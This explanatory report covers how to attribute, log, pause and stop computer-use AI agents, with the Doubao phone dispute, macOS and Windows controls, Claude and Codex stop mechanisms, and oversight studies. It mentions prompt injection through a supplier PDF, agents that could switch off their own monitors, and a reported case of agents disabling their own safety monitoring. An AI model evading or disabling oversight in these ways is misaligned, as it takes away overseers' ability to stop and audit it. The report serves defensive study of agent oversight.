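These marks could reveal one way that 1,240.00 becomes 12,400.00. The agent types "1240.00", which takes seven keystrokes. Partway through, the bookkeeper presses 0, thinking her spreadsheet has focus, and the form now contains 12400.00. The agent's log correctly shows that it typed 1240.00, but the next screenshot shows 12400.00. A record of the marks would show an investigator seven injected keystrokes and one from the keyboard.

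However, a program has to be monitoring input to record the flag when Windows delivers the event, which means giving that program access to every keystroke.

The Windows flag also shows only that some software sent the event. If the bookkeeper used voice control and said "click Submit", her click could carry the same flag as the agent's, and so could text from an on-screen keyboard or a password manager. A bank that rejected all injected input would lock out customers who can't use a mouse. If it accepted input only from approved assistive tools, it would have to decide which tools qualify, as Apple and Google now do.

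A process ID is more specific, but the operating system reuses these IDs, so a month later one is little help in identifying the process unless the log also includes the program's name.

The absence of a flag marking input as software-generated is weaker evidence than its presence, because software with deep access to the system, such as a driver, can produce input that looks as if it came from a device. If the agent presses Submit through the accessibility tree, there may also be no mouse event to flag, so even a complete log of clicks could omit the press.

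Websites have even less information for telling an agent's input from a person's. Browsers distinguish clicks created by a script on the page from clicks that arrive through the operating system, but they treat all clicks from the operating system as genuine, whether a person or an agent caused them. An online accounting service, for example, can't use this check to detect an agent that controls the mouse from outside the browser.

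### Separate devices and accounts

On Linux, an agent that uses libei has its own emulated device, so the compositor can tell its clicks from those of the physical mouse. Applications usually can't, because Wayland normally groups all the pointing devices on a desktop into one "seat" and doesn't tell the application which device a click came from. A company that wants a record of which clicks were the agent's would need the compositor to log them.

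Giving the agent a separate account makes its input easier to tell from a person's. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that Windows will attribute everything in an agent workspace to "a distinct agent identity, separate from users", and that administrators will be able to observe agents with their usual account and event-log tools. If the accounting program was open only in the agent's session at 10:14, the click on Submit couldn't have come from the bookkeeper's mouse. Microsoft also planned to build the functions of Sysmon, its more detailed logging tool, into Windows. Sysmon records events such as network connections, so it would help more in investigating a leaked bank statement than a wrong amount.

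An agent that works in the bookkeeper's own session runs under her account, so the event log doesn't distinguish its actions from hers. Even if the agent has a separate Windows account, the ledger will show her name if she has signed the agent in to the accounting program with her password. Someone would then have to compare the ledger's times with the Windows log to tell who made each entry. Giving the agent its own accounting login avoids this, but separate accounts still don't show whether the agent was following her request or a hidden instruction in the PDF.

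### The Doubao phone

In December 2025, app developers in China had to deal with an agent they couldn't tell from its user. On the 1st, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant built into the operating system. Only developers and people in the industry could buy the phone.

Lv, Li and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that ZTE had given ByteDance's assistant INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that phone makers usually keep for their own system components. The assistant could read the screen and simulate taps in other companies' apps without those companies' cooperation. A user could ask it aloud to order something, track a parcel or answer a message.

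Two days after the launch, users reported that WeChat, a messaging and payment app central to daily life in China, had logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank asked customers to disable the assistant before continuing in their apps. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay also blocked the phone, according to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026). WeChat said that it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls.

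Sacks reports that the banks could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, which left openings for fraud. They could evidently detect that the assistant was on the phone, since their apps asked customers to turn it off. Detecting the assistant is much easier than identifying which taps it made, which may be why the banks objected to its presence instead of blocking particular taps.

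Agents on some other phones use the accessibility interface for the same purpose. Sacks describes a Chinese research institute's study of six phones, which found that the assistants turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users and could then read everything on the screen. Some turned the permission off after the task, but others left it on after hailing a ride. A bank that responded by refusing every phone with an accessibility service running would shut out its blind customers.

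ByteDance's Doubao team denied hacking anything. It confirmed that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission but said that users had to authorise the assistant before it could use it. The team also said that the assistant wouldn't make payments or verify a user's identity, and that ByteDance wouldn't store screen content in the cloud for training. This response addresses the complaint that the agent acted without its user's consent, but a bank with a disputed transfer would still have to rely on ByteDance's statement that the assistant hadn't tapped Confirm.

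On 5 December, ByteDance restricted the assistant's use in finance, score farming and some games, according to a timeline in DoNews' *豆包手机助手*. In February 2026, ByteDance dismissed reports of a security flaw in the assistant as a smear campaign, but said it had strengthened its protections.

### Security or self-interest

Defenders of the phone accused the other companies of protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University whom Sacks quotes, said that Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". An agent that orders dinner directly skips the advertisements a person would see while ordering. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, likewise expects agents to cut apps' advertising income, but he also asked who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake.

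Alipay's next move gives the accusation some support. In June 2026 it introduced its own agent, Abao, which works across the small programs that merchants run inside Alipay. *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains that Abao reads the screen and simulates taps where a merchant hasn't built a direct connection. Users who switch to the AI version authorise this for every merchant by default, although payments still need separate confirmation. So Alipay doesn't object to simulated taps as such, but it can log which taps its own agent makes, and it couldn't do that with ByteDance's.

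Commercial motives explain the banks' reaction less well, because advertising matters less to them. A company that runs a shopping app could make the same decision for security or out of self-interest, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more.

ByteDance also had its own interests. When its second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026, a reporter for 每日经济新闻 couldn't get the assistant to post, order food or shop in WeChat, Meituan or Taobao, but found that it could use ByteDance's own products (*“豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026).

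Those limits came from ByteDance's new Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) explains that developers can use it to allow or refuse the assistant by app, page and intended action, and to forbid screenshots. For the first 30 days, the assistant stayed out of other companies' apps unless those companies had accepted it. After that, ByteDance began letting the assistant into apps whose developers hadn't replied, depending on the risk. According to the legal commentary that 虎嗅网 published, it is doubtful that silence counts as consent.

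By 14 October, 151 apps had refused, including 65 connected with Tencent, which owns WeChat, and 23 with Alibaba. DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao as AI assistants, also refused. People can still use these apps by hand.

SAEP determines where ByteDance's assistant may act. Yicai Global describes no mark that identifies the assistant's taps, so an app that accepts the assistant might still be unable to tell them from the owner's. The protocol works only because ByteDance's assistant complies with it, and another company's agent with the same permission could ignore it.

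A phone's owner can be locked out of an app even when the agent does nothing. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra users reported device warnings and forced log-outs when they signed in to Honor of Kings, a Tencent game. ByteDance said the assistant had performed no operations in Tencent's games, and by mid-October nobody had confirmed the cause. If Tencent's controls had reacted to the phone itself, people playing by hand lost access because of an agent they weren't using.

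Direct connections avoid much of the attribution problem because the app can require the agent to identify itself. The second Doubao phone tries them first and simulates taps only as a fallback, according to 虎嗅网's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026). A rival phone agent, STEPX Neo, never reads the screen or simulates taps. Nearly a hundred companies agreed to work with it, including Alipay and Meituan, which had both refused Doubao. They may have liked knowing which actions were the agent's, but they also got to choose what it could do. Meituan, for example, opened its errand service but kept food delivery closed. WeChat's own agent pays from a separate "AI card", which should make its purchases easy to find in the payment records.

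### The activity indicator in macOS 27.3

On a Mac, the bookkeeper can at least find out which programs are controlling others. In its announcement of macOS 27.3, which Tsai quotes, Apple promised an indicator that appears whenever a program uses System & App Protection Override to control another. The indicator sits in the menu bar and shows a count of these programs. According to Gruber, clicking it opens a list, and each entry expands to show which privileged features the program has used and when.

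Mac users get no such history for Full Disk Access. For the invoice, the indicator's history might show that the agent was controlling another program at 10:14. Gruber mentions features and times but no buttons or amounts, so the history probably wouldn't show whether the agent typed 12,400.00. It also covers only recent use. Gruber thinks programs stay on the list for about an hour after they stop, so the bookkeeper would have to look that morning.

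The constant indicator on Gruber's Mac showed a count of 10, so an agent that started clicking while he was away would only change it to 11. In November he complained, in a passage Tsai quotes, that the indicator wasn't helping him notice unusual activity and might make him miss a program that was misusing its access.

Beta testers could hide the indicator with a typed command. In the release candidate, Apple blocked that and added a switch for each program, so a user can turn the indicator off for a clipboard manager she runs all day and leave it on for the agent. Changing the switch requires an administrator to authenticate, so an agent shouldn't be able to turn off the indicator for itself.

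That answers much of the complaint, but Gruber found two problems. If four programs have the switch off and a fifth sets off the indicator, the count is 5, and the list shows all five without marking which one set it off. Apple could fix this by putting that program at the top of the list. Also, even with every switch off, a plainer menu-bar item remains, and users can't remove it.

### When restrictions hit the monitors

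Software that monitors agents needs much of the same access as the agents. It has to observe other programs to log which window was in front at a given time or to record the marks that help tell an agent's keystrokes from a person's, so the rules meant for malware and agents also apply to it.

In macOS 27.0, Apple removed employers' ability to grant Accessibility permission through a configuration profile without asking the employee. Security tools were among the programs that relied on this. Apple had deprecated it in macOS 26.2, according to documentation quoted in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. Employees now see a prompt with "Allow" already selected, and they can decline. Security vendors objected in another Apple forum thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. One developer's monitor uses the permission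 only to read the title of the window in front. The monitor runs in the background with no window of its own, so the developer asked how it could show a prompt.

The test versions also failed in ways that would mislead an investigator. One team found that in the fifth beta, the profile installed normally and looked valid, but macOS ignored the part about Accessibility, so an audit would have wrongly shown that the monitor was working. Another team found that if a user turned the permission off and on again, the monitor's own check succeeded but its requests for information failed. Its log would then be empty even if the agent had been active.

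Apple's engineer said that the company was still fixing bugs, but that users' ability to turn the permission off was intentional: "We really want the user to be in control here." After a later beta, a developer reported that the profile was granting the permission again and that users could turn it on or off. Apple's documentation still describes the profile's ability to grant the permission as removed, but the main change for vendors may be that users can now turn it off.

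Administrators complain that employees can disable a security tool at any time and that the company has to write its own software to detect this. Apple's position has some merit, because a tool with this permission can read an employee's private messages, and under the old rule the employee might never have known the tool was there. But if an agent can change the switch through System Settings, it can turn off the tool that monitors it, so the switch needs a prompt that only a person can answer. On company-owned machines, Apple could let the administrator lock the permission on and show the employee a permanent notice.

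macOS 27.3 adds a further complication. A monitor isn't assistive technology, so under the new division it presumably belongs with agents in System & App Protection Override. If it runs all day, it will also keep the activity indicator on all day unless someone turns off its switch.

### How much of the screen to record

The screenshot that shows 12,400.00 in the form also shows the half-covered email window behind it. At four screenshots per invoice, five hundred invoices a week produce 2,000 pictures of the bookkeeper's desktop. Anyone who breaks into the log can see whatever was on her screen, including emails from people who never agreed to have them recorded.

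The Doubao phone raised privacy concerns early. Sacks describes a widely shared video in which a user's bank balance was visible in Doubao on other devices with the same login. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, publicly questioned the safety of sending screens to the cloud, according to 虎嗅网's *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026). An industry expert cited by Sacks said that for tasks that need planning, the assistant uploads a picture of the screen at each step, but ByteDance's servers don't store the pictures. Not storing them protects the user's privacy, but it also means ByteDance has no pictures on its servers to check if she later disputes an order.

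Accessibility records take up less space than screenshots and can reveal less. The line for Submit contains the names of a button and a window, and adding the supplier and amount would be enough to answer most questions about the invoice. But if the log stores every accessibility tree the agent reads, it may include the full text of her email, which is easier to search than a screenshot. The log should keep only the control the agent used and the fields it changed.

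For an agent in the bookkeeper's session, a reasonable compromise is to log a line of text for every action and take a screenshot only before an action that submits, pays or sends something. That produces 500 screenshots a week, and if the agent's program crops them to the accounting window, none should include her email. On a separate desktop, the company can keep every screenshot because only the agent's work is on the screen.

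The cropped picture doesn't include the PDF, so it can't show whether a false amount in small type misled the agent. The company already has the PDF, so the log only needs to identify the exact file the agent opened. The company also has to keep the log long enough to investigate late reports. The supplier took a month to report the overpayment, and a company that deletes its logs after a week would no longer have the log of what the agent did.

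## Stopping an agent and taking back control

A log may help the company recover its 11,160.00, but the bookkeeper would rather have stopped the agent at 10:14, after it typed 12,400.00 and before it pressed Submit. She would have had a few seconds to notice the wrong amount and react. Once the invoice had gone through, it would be too late to stop the agent, and she would need a way to undo the submission.

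Pausing and stopping also differ. A paused agent carries on with the same task when the person lets it, while a stopped one does nothing more until someone gives it a new instruction. How easy each of these is depends partly on where the agent works:

| | Agent in the user's session | Agent on a separate desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Easy if it uses the window in front, harder if it works in the background | Nothing appears on the user's screen unless the product shows a live view |
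| Pause | Often necessary, because the two may share a keyboard and mouse | Rarely necessary, because the user's typing can't collide with the agent's |
| Stop | Usually through the agent's own program | Also from outside, by switching off the desktop |
| Undo | Hard to separate the agent's changes from the user's | Easier for the desktop itself, which the company can reset |

Switching off a virtual machine stops an agent even if the agent's program has frozen. If the agent runs in the bookkeeper's own session, she would first try the program's stop command and, if that failed, would have to force the program to quit. She can do both from the keyboard in front of her. To stop an agent in a data centre, she needs a working connection, and turning off her own PC won't stop it.

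Users can't always rely on the computer going to sleep to stop an agent. Anthropic says Claude's screen control works only while the computer is awake. But Microsoft lists a known issue in its agent workspace preview that keeps Windows from going to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation. The user has to close the conversation or quit Copilot.

No setup can undo everything an agent does. For example, resetting a desktop doesn't withdraw an invoice the agent has already submitted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions. For an invoice, that would mean saving a draft and letting the bookkeeper submit it.

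### Claude's Escape key

Claude Code has a stop key that works from any program on a Mac. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. The first time Claude uses the computer in response to a message, a notification appears to say so and to give Escape as the way to stop it.
2. The user presses Escape in whatever program she is using, or Control-C in the terminal where Claude Code is running.
3. Claude Code aborts the current action, brings back the windows it had hidden and returns control to her.

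Because the key works anywhere, she doesn't have to find the right window first, which could use up the few seconds she has.

Pressing Escape stops Claude, but in most programs it also closes a dialog, usually with the same effect as Cancel. Claude Code therefore keeps the key press from reaching the program in front. Otherwise, stopping Claude while an accounting program was asking a question could also answer the question. Anthropic says it blocks the key press to guard against prompt injection, so that nobody can use a false instruction to make Escape dismiss a dialog, such as a warning the user should see.

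Pressing Escape stops Claude but doesn't undo what it has already done. If the bookkeeper presses it at 10:14:08, a second after Claude pressed Submit, the wrong invoice stays in the ledger. If she presses it a few seconds earlier, before Submit, the form still contains 12,400.00, and she has to correct it herself.

Claude Code also allows only one session at a time to control the computer. A session takes a lock with its first screen action and keeps it until the session exits, even if the task has finished or the user has pressed Escape. Any other session that tries to use the screen gets an error naming the one that holds the lock. So two sessions can't type into the same form at the same time, and pressing Escape in one doesn't let another take over the mouse. The lock presumably has no effect on Codex or any other company's agent, so the bookkeeper would have to stop those separately.

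### Waiting while the user types

Claude's desktop app can avoid many conflicts with the user without anyone pressing a stop key. On macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows by default and leaves the pointer and keyboard to the user. Anthropic says Claude "generally waits" if the user is typing, and asks permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. Users who prefer to have Claude take over the screen can choose the "Full control" setting.

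Waiting would probably prevent the stray 0 that turns 1240.00 into 12400.00. But the pause ends by itself, so typing isn't a dependable way to keep Claude paused. If the bookkeeper starts correcting the form and then stops to check the PDF, Claude may resume. Claude would also need a new screenshot before acting, because the bookkeeper may have changed the form.

Background work is convenient, but it makes mistakes harder to notice. Codex on Windows instead takes over the active desktop, so the bookkeeper can easily see what it's doing but can't do other work at the same time.

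### Codex on a locked Mac

In May 2026, OpenAI let Codex use a Mac whose owner had locked the screen and left. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes people sending tasks from their phones for Codex to carry out in the Mac's programs. The feature is off until the user enables it. OpenAI explains what happens then:

1. Codex installs an authorization plug-in, a component that takes part in the process by which macOS unlocks.
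2. The user locks the Mac and later sends a task from a connected device.
3. When the task needs a program on the Mac, Codex checks that the request to unlock belongs to an active, trusted task, and unlocks the Mac for a short time.
4. While the desktop is unlocked, Codex covers every display and blocks local use.
5. If Codex detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again. It can't unlock the Mac automatically after that until the user has unlocked it by hand.

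Relocking is a sensible response to unexpected input, because Codex can't distinguish the owner's keystrokes from a stranger's. The lock screen keeps a stranger out, and the owner can still sign in as usual. But accidental input also interrupts the work. If a cleaner bumps the mouse in the evening, Codex can't use the Mac's programs again until the owner comes back.

The cover stops passers-by from reading the bookkeeper's email, but it also hides the agent's work. According to MacRumors, it shows that Codex is using the Mac, with a prompt to press a key or click to unlock it. A colleague could see that Codex was busy and could interrupt it, but couldn't see that it had typed 12,400.00.

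Relocking may not end the whole task either. Codex runs commands and edits files under separate settings, so it could presumably keep doing both while the screen is locked.

### Prompts that only a person should answer

Prompts that request administrator rights or new permissions need a trusted path most. If an agent could answer them, every other limit on it would depend on the model's good behaviour.

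On Windows, the secure desktop stops ordinary agents from answering requests for administrator rights. Codex can't answer such requests on a Mac either, but OpenAI doesn't say whether macOS or Codex itself imposes this limit. A limit in macOS would also apply to other companies' agents, but one in Codex would apply only to Codex, and OpenAI could remove it in an update or break it by mistake.

The same distinction applies to the other controls:

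| Limit or control | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|
| An agent can't answer a request for administrator rights on Windows | Windows, unless someone has changed the default |
| An agent can't control programs the user left out on macOS 27.3 | macOS, unless the user chose the full override |
| Codex can't approve security prompts on a Mac | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Escape stops Claude | Anthropic's program |
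| Claude waits while the user types | Anthropic's program, "generally" |
| Codex relocks the Mac on local input | OpenAI's software, working through the macOS unlock process |

The operating system enforces some limits on what an agent can access, but the maker's own software provides most of the ways to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to make these controls work, but a person who uses three agents has to learn three sets of them, and each set could fail along with its program. An operating system could offer a single control for all agents. Hutterer's libei prototype for GNOME, for example, let the user disconnect any program that was sending input.

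### Stopping an agent by voice or switch

Suppose the bookkeeper controls her computer by voice. When she says "press Escape", her voice-control program injects the key press, much as an agent would. She couldn't use a stop key that responded only to the physical keyboard, or answer a security prompt that refused all injected input.

Anthropic documents Escape and Control-C as ways to stop Claude Code, but no separate command for voice or switch control. Saying "press Escape" to voice control may still work. Anthropic says Claude Code consumes the Escape key press so that prompt injection can't use it, which suggests that it also catches key presses generated by software, including those from voice control. This is an inference from one line of documentation, and someone with a Mac could check it in a minute.

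Codex may have a similar problem. It operates the Mac with injected input, so it must have a way to ignore its own clicks, or it would keep locking itself out. If it ignores all software-generated input, someone sitting at the Mac who controls it by voice can't interrupt Codex by speaking. Someone using a switch that connects as a keyboard could probably still interrupt it. These are inferences too, because OpenAI mentions only "local keyboard or pointer input".

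A person with a tremor may instead press keys by accident. Pressing Escape would stop Claude. With Codex, pressing any key would relock the Mac, and she would have to unlock it by hand before Codex could continue.

On Windows, assistive technology can reach a security prompt if it runs on the secure desktop or if the prompt is moved to the ordinary desktop. Someone whose voice-control program supports neither option would presumably need another person to answer the prompt. On Linux, each program that uses libei has its own emulated device, so a desktop could in principle accept a stop command from a voice-control program and ignore one from the agent. Apple could use its new entitlement for assistive technology to make the same distinction. The Linux and Apple possibilities are inferences from how the systems work, not documented features.

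Much of the conflict goes away if stopping and approving have different rules. A faked stop may lose the user a few minutes and leave a half-filled form to tidy up, whereas a faked approval may give a program administrator rights. The system can therefore accept stop commands from almost any source, including voice control and on-screen keyboards, while accepting approvals only through a trusted path. Resuming also needs the trusted path, because an agent that could press Continue could cancel its user's decision to stop it.

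The bookkeeper might also use her phone to stop the agent. The phone has its own assistive features, and an agent on her computer normally can't reach it. One exception is iPhone Mirroring, a Mac program that displays and operates the owner's phone, which jxnl.co lists among the things Codex can use.

### Whether people step in

A stop key helps only if someone sees a reason to press it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that public documentation can show whether a product has a control, but not whether people understand or use it. Several recent studies have examined what people do, and most of the results are discouraging.

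In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm a computer-use agent called Magentic-UI. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser at any time, and approve irreversible actions. Each ran three tasks at once. Excluding runs that ended in technical errors or ran out of time, person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the basket held only two.

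Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These effect sizes are rough because the sample was small, and the test covered answers to questions, not payments. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, and the same reasoning would apply to an agent that opens the right invoice PDF, finds the right field and misreads a decimal point.

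Asking for approval at each step is meant to make people check what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the usual result, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may come from differences between people, since those who approve quickly will get through more prompts.

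An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding human review of every prompt would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The experiment may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no projects at risk. Shell commands are also harder to judge than an amount on a form. But the tendency also appears in ordinary use, where Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't reading them.

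The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something done differently, but the rate suggests that people engage more with a question they can understand and have an opinion about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports this. It analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

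A plan to copy the invoice total into the form and submit it would look fine, because the plan doesn't contain the mistake. The bookkeeper would be much more likely to catch the mistake if a single prompt before submission showed 12,400.00 beside the matching line of the PDF. But if she got that prompt for all five hundred invoices a week, she would probably start approving them without looking.

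Supervision does help in some situations. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied interfaces designed to manipulate people, such as by making a harmful choice the default. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they found supervising mentally tiring, felt less in control, and noticed fewer of the tricks because they were concentrating on the agent. They watched recordings, so the study didn't test whether they would have stopped a live agent in time.

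*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often don't notice lapses in their own oversight. The research combined 12 interviews with a controlled study of 36 people using coding agents. It tested both visible failures and silent ones, in which nothing prompts the user to check. A wrong amount in an otherwise correct form would be a silent failure.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers a break, or moving them to other work, when they miss the errors. A company could do this with invoices, as long as it kept the planted errors out of the ledger.

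### The demand for unattended work

Many people want agents so that they don't have to watch the work being done. Eight of the twelve participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running, do something else, and come back to review the result. Shortly before Codex gained its locked-screen mode, OpenAI added a mode in which an agent works towards a goal for hours or days. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a company using Claude Code, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning.

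Experienced users don't give up control completely. *The Data Is In, and It's Weird* (2026), a blog post on how people use Claude Code, reports that new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. According to the post, this suggests that they both delegate more and intervene more. The Decoder, a news site, interprets Anthropic's research differently, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate was nearly twice that of new users but still below one in ten, and an interruption doesn't show that anything had gone wrong.

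People interviewed about their work with agents also describe watching them selectively. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing its work afterwards. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work in software watched more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several skipped the agent's written reasoning because it was too long. Watching selectively is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it works badly for rare mistakes in routine tasks, such as a misread invoice.

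Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

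Auto mode replaces a tired human reviewer with an AI that doesn't tire, but the user may not be able to direct it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares research proposals with five commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control. Claude Code does let users add rules for actions it must always refuse. A rule against sending money would be easy to write, but the reviewer would need to know the correct amount to enforce a rule against entering the wrong one.

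### Microsoft's emergency brake

Microsoft has argued that people must keep the power to stop a model, even if they rarely use it. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft that the company published in September to guide its own models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft puts human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at any task it can complete only by working around the rules.

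A code of conduct shapes what a model tries to do, so it fails if training doesn't succeed or an attacker takes over the model. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for controls that don't depend on the model. He wants an authorized person always to be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He also wants companies to treat models like powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and to limit their access from outside the model. He calls for tamper-proof records that people can read, and audits that don't rely on the model under review.

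Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A stop control run by the agent's own program, such as Claude's Escape key, protects well against ordinary mistakes but less well against an agent that can change that program. An off switch outside the agent's desktop is closer to what Nadella describes.

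Nadella's proposal doesn't specify who the authorized person is. An administrator could shut down a compromised model on every desktop at once, but only the bookkeeper is likely to notice that one supplier's invoice is ten times too high, so both need to be able to stop the agent. Neither may be there at night, so an agent working then needs to stop by itself under set conditions, such as when an invoice exceeds its purchase order, and wait until one of them returns.
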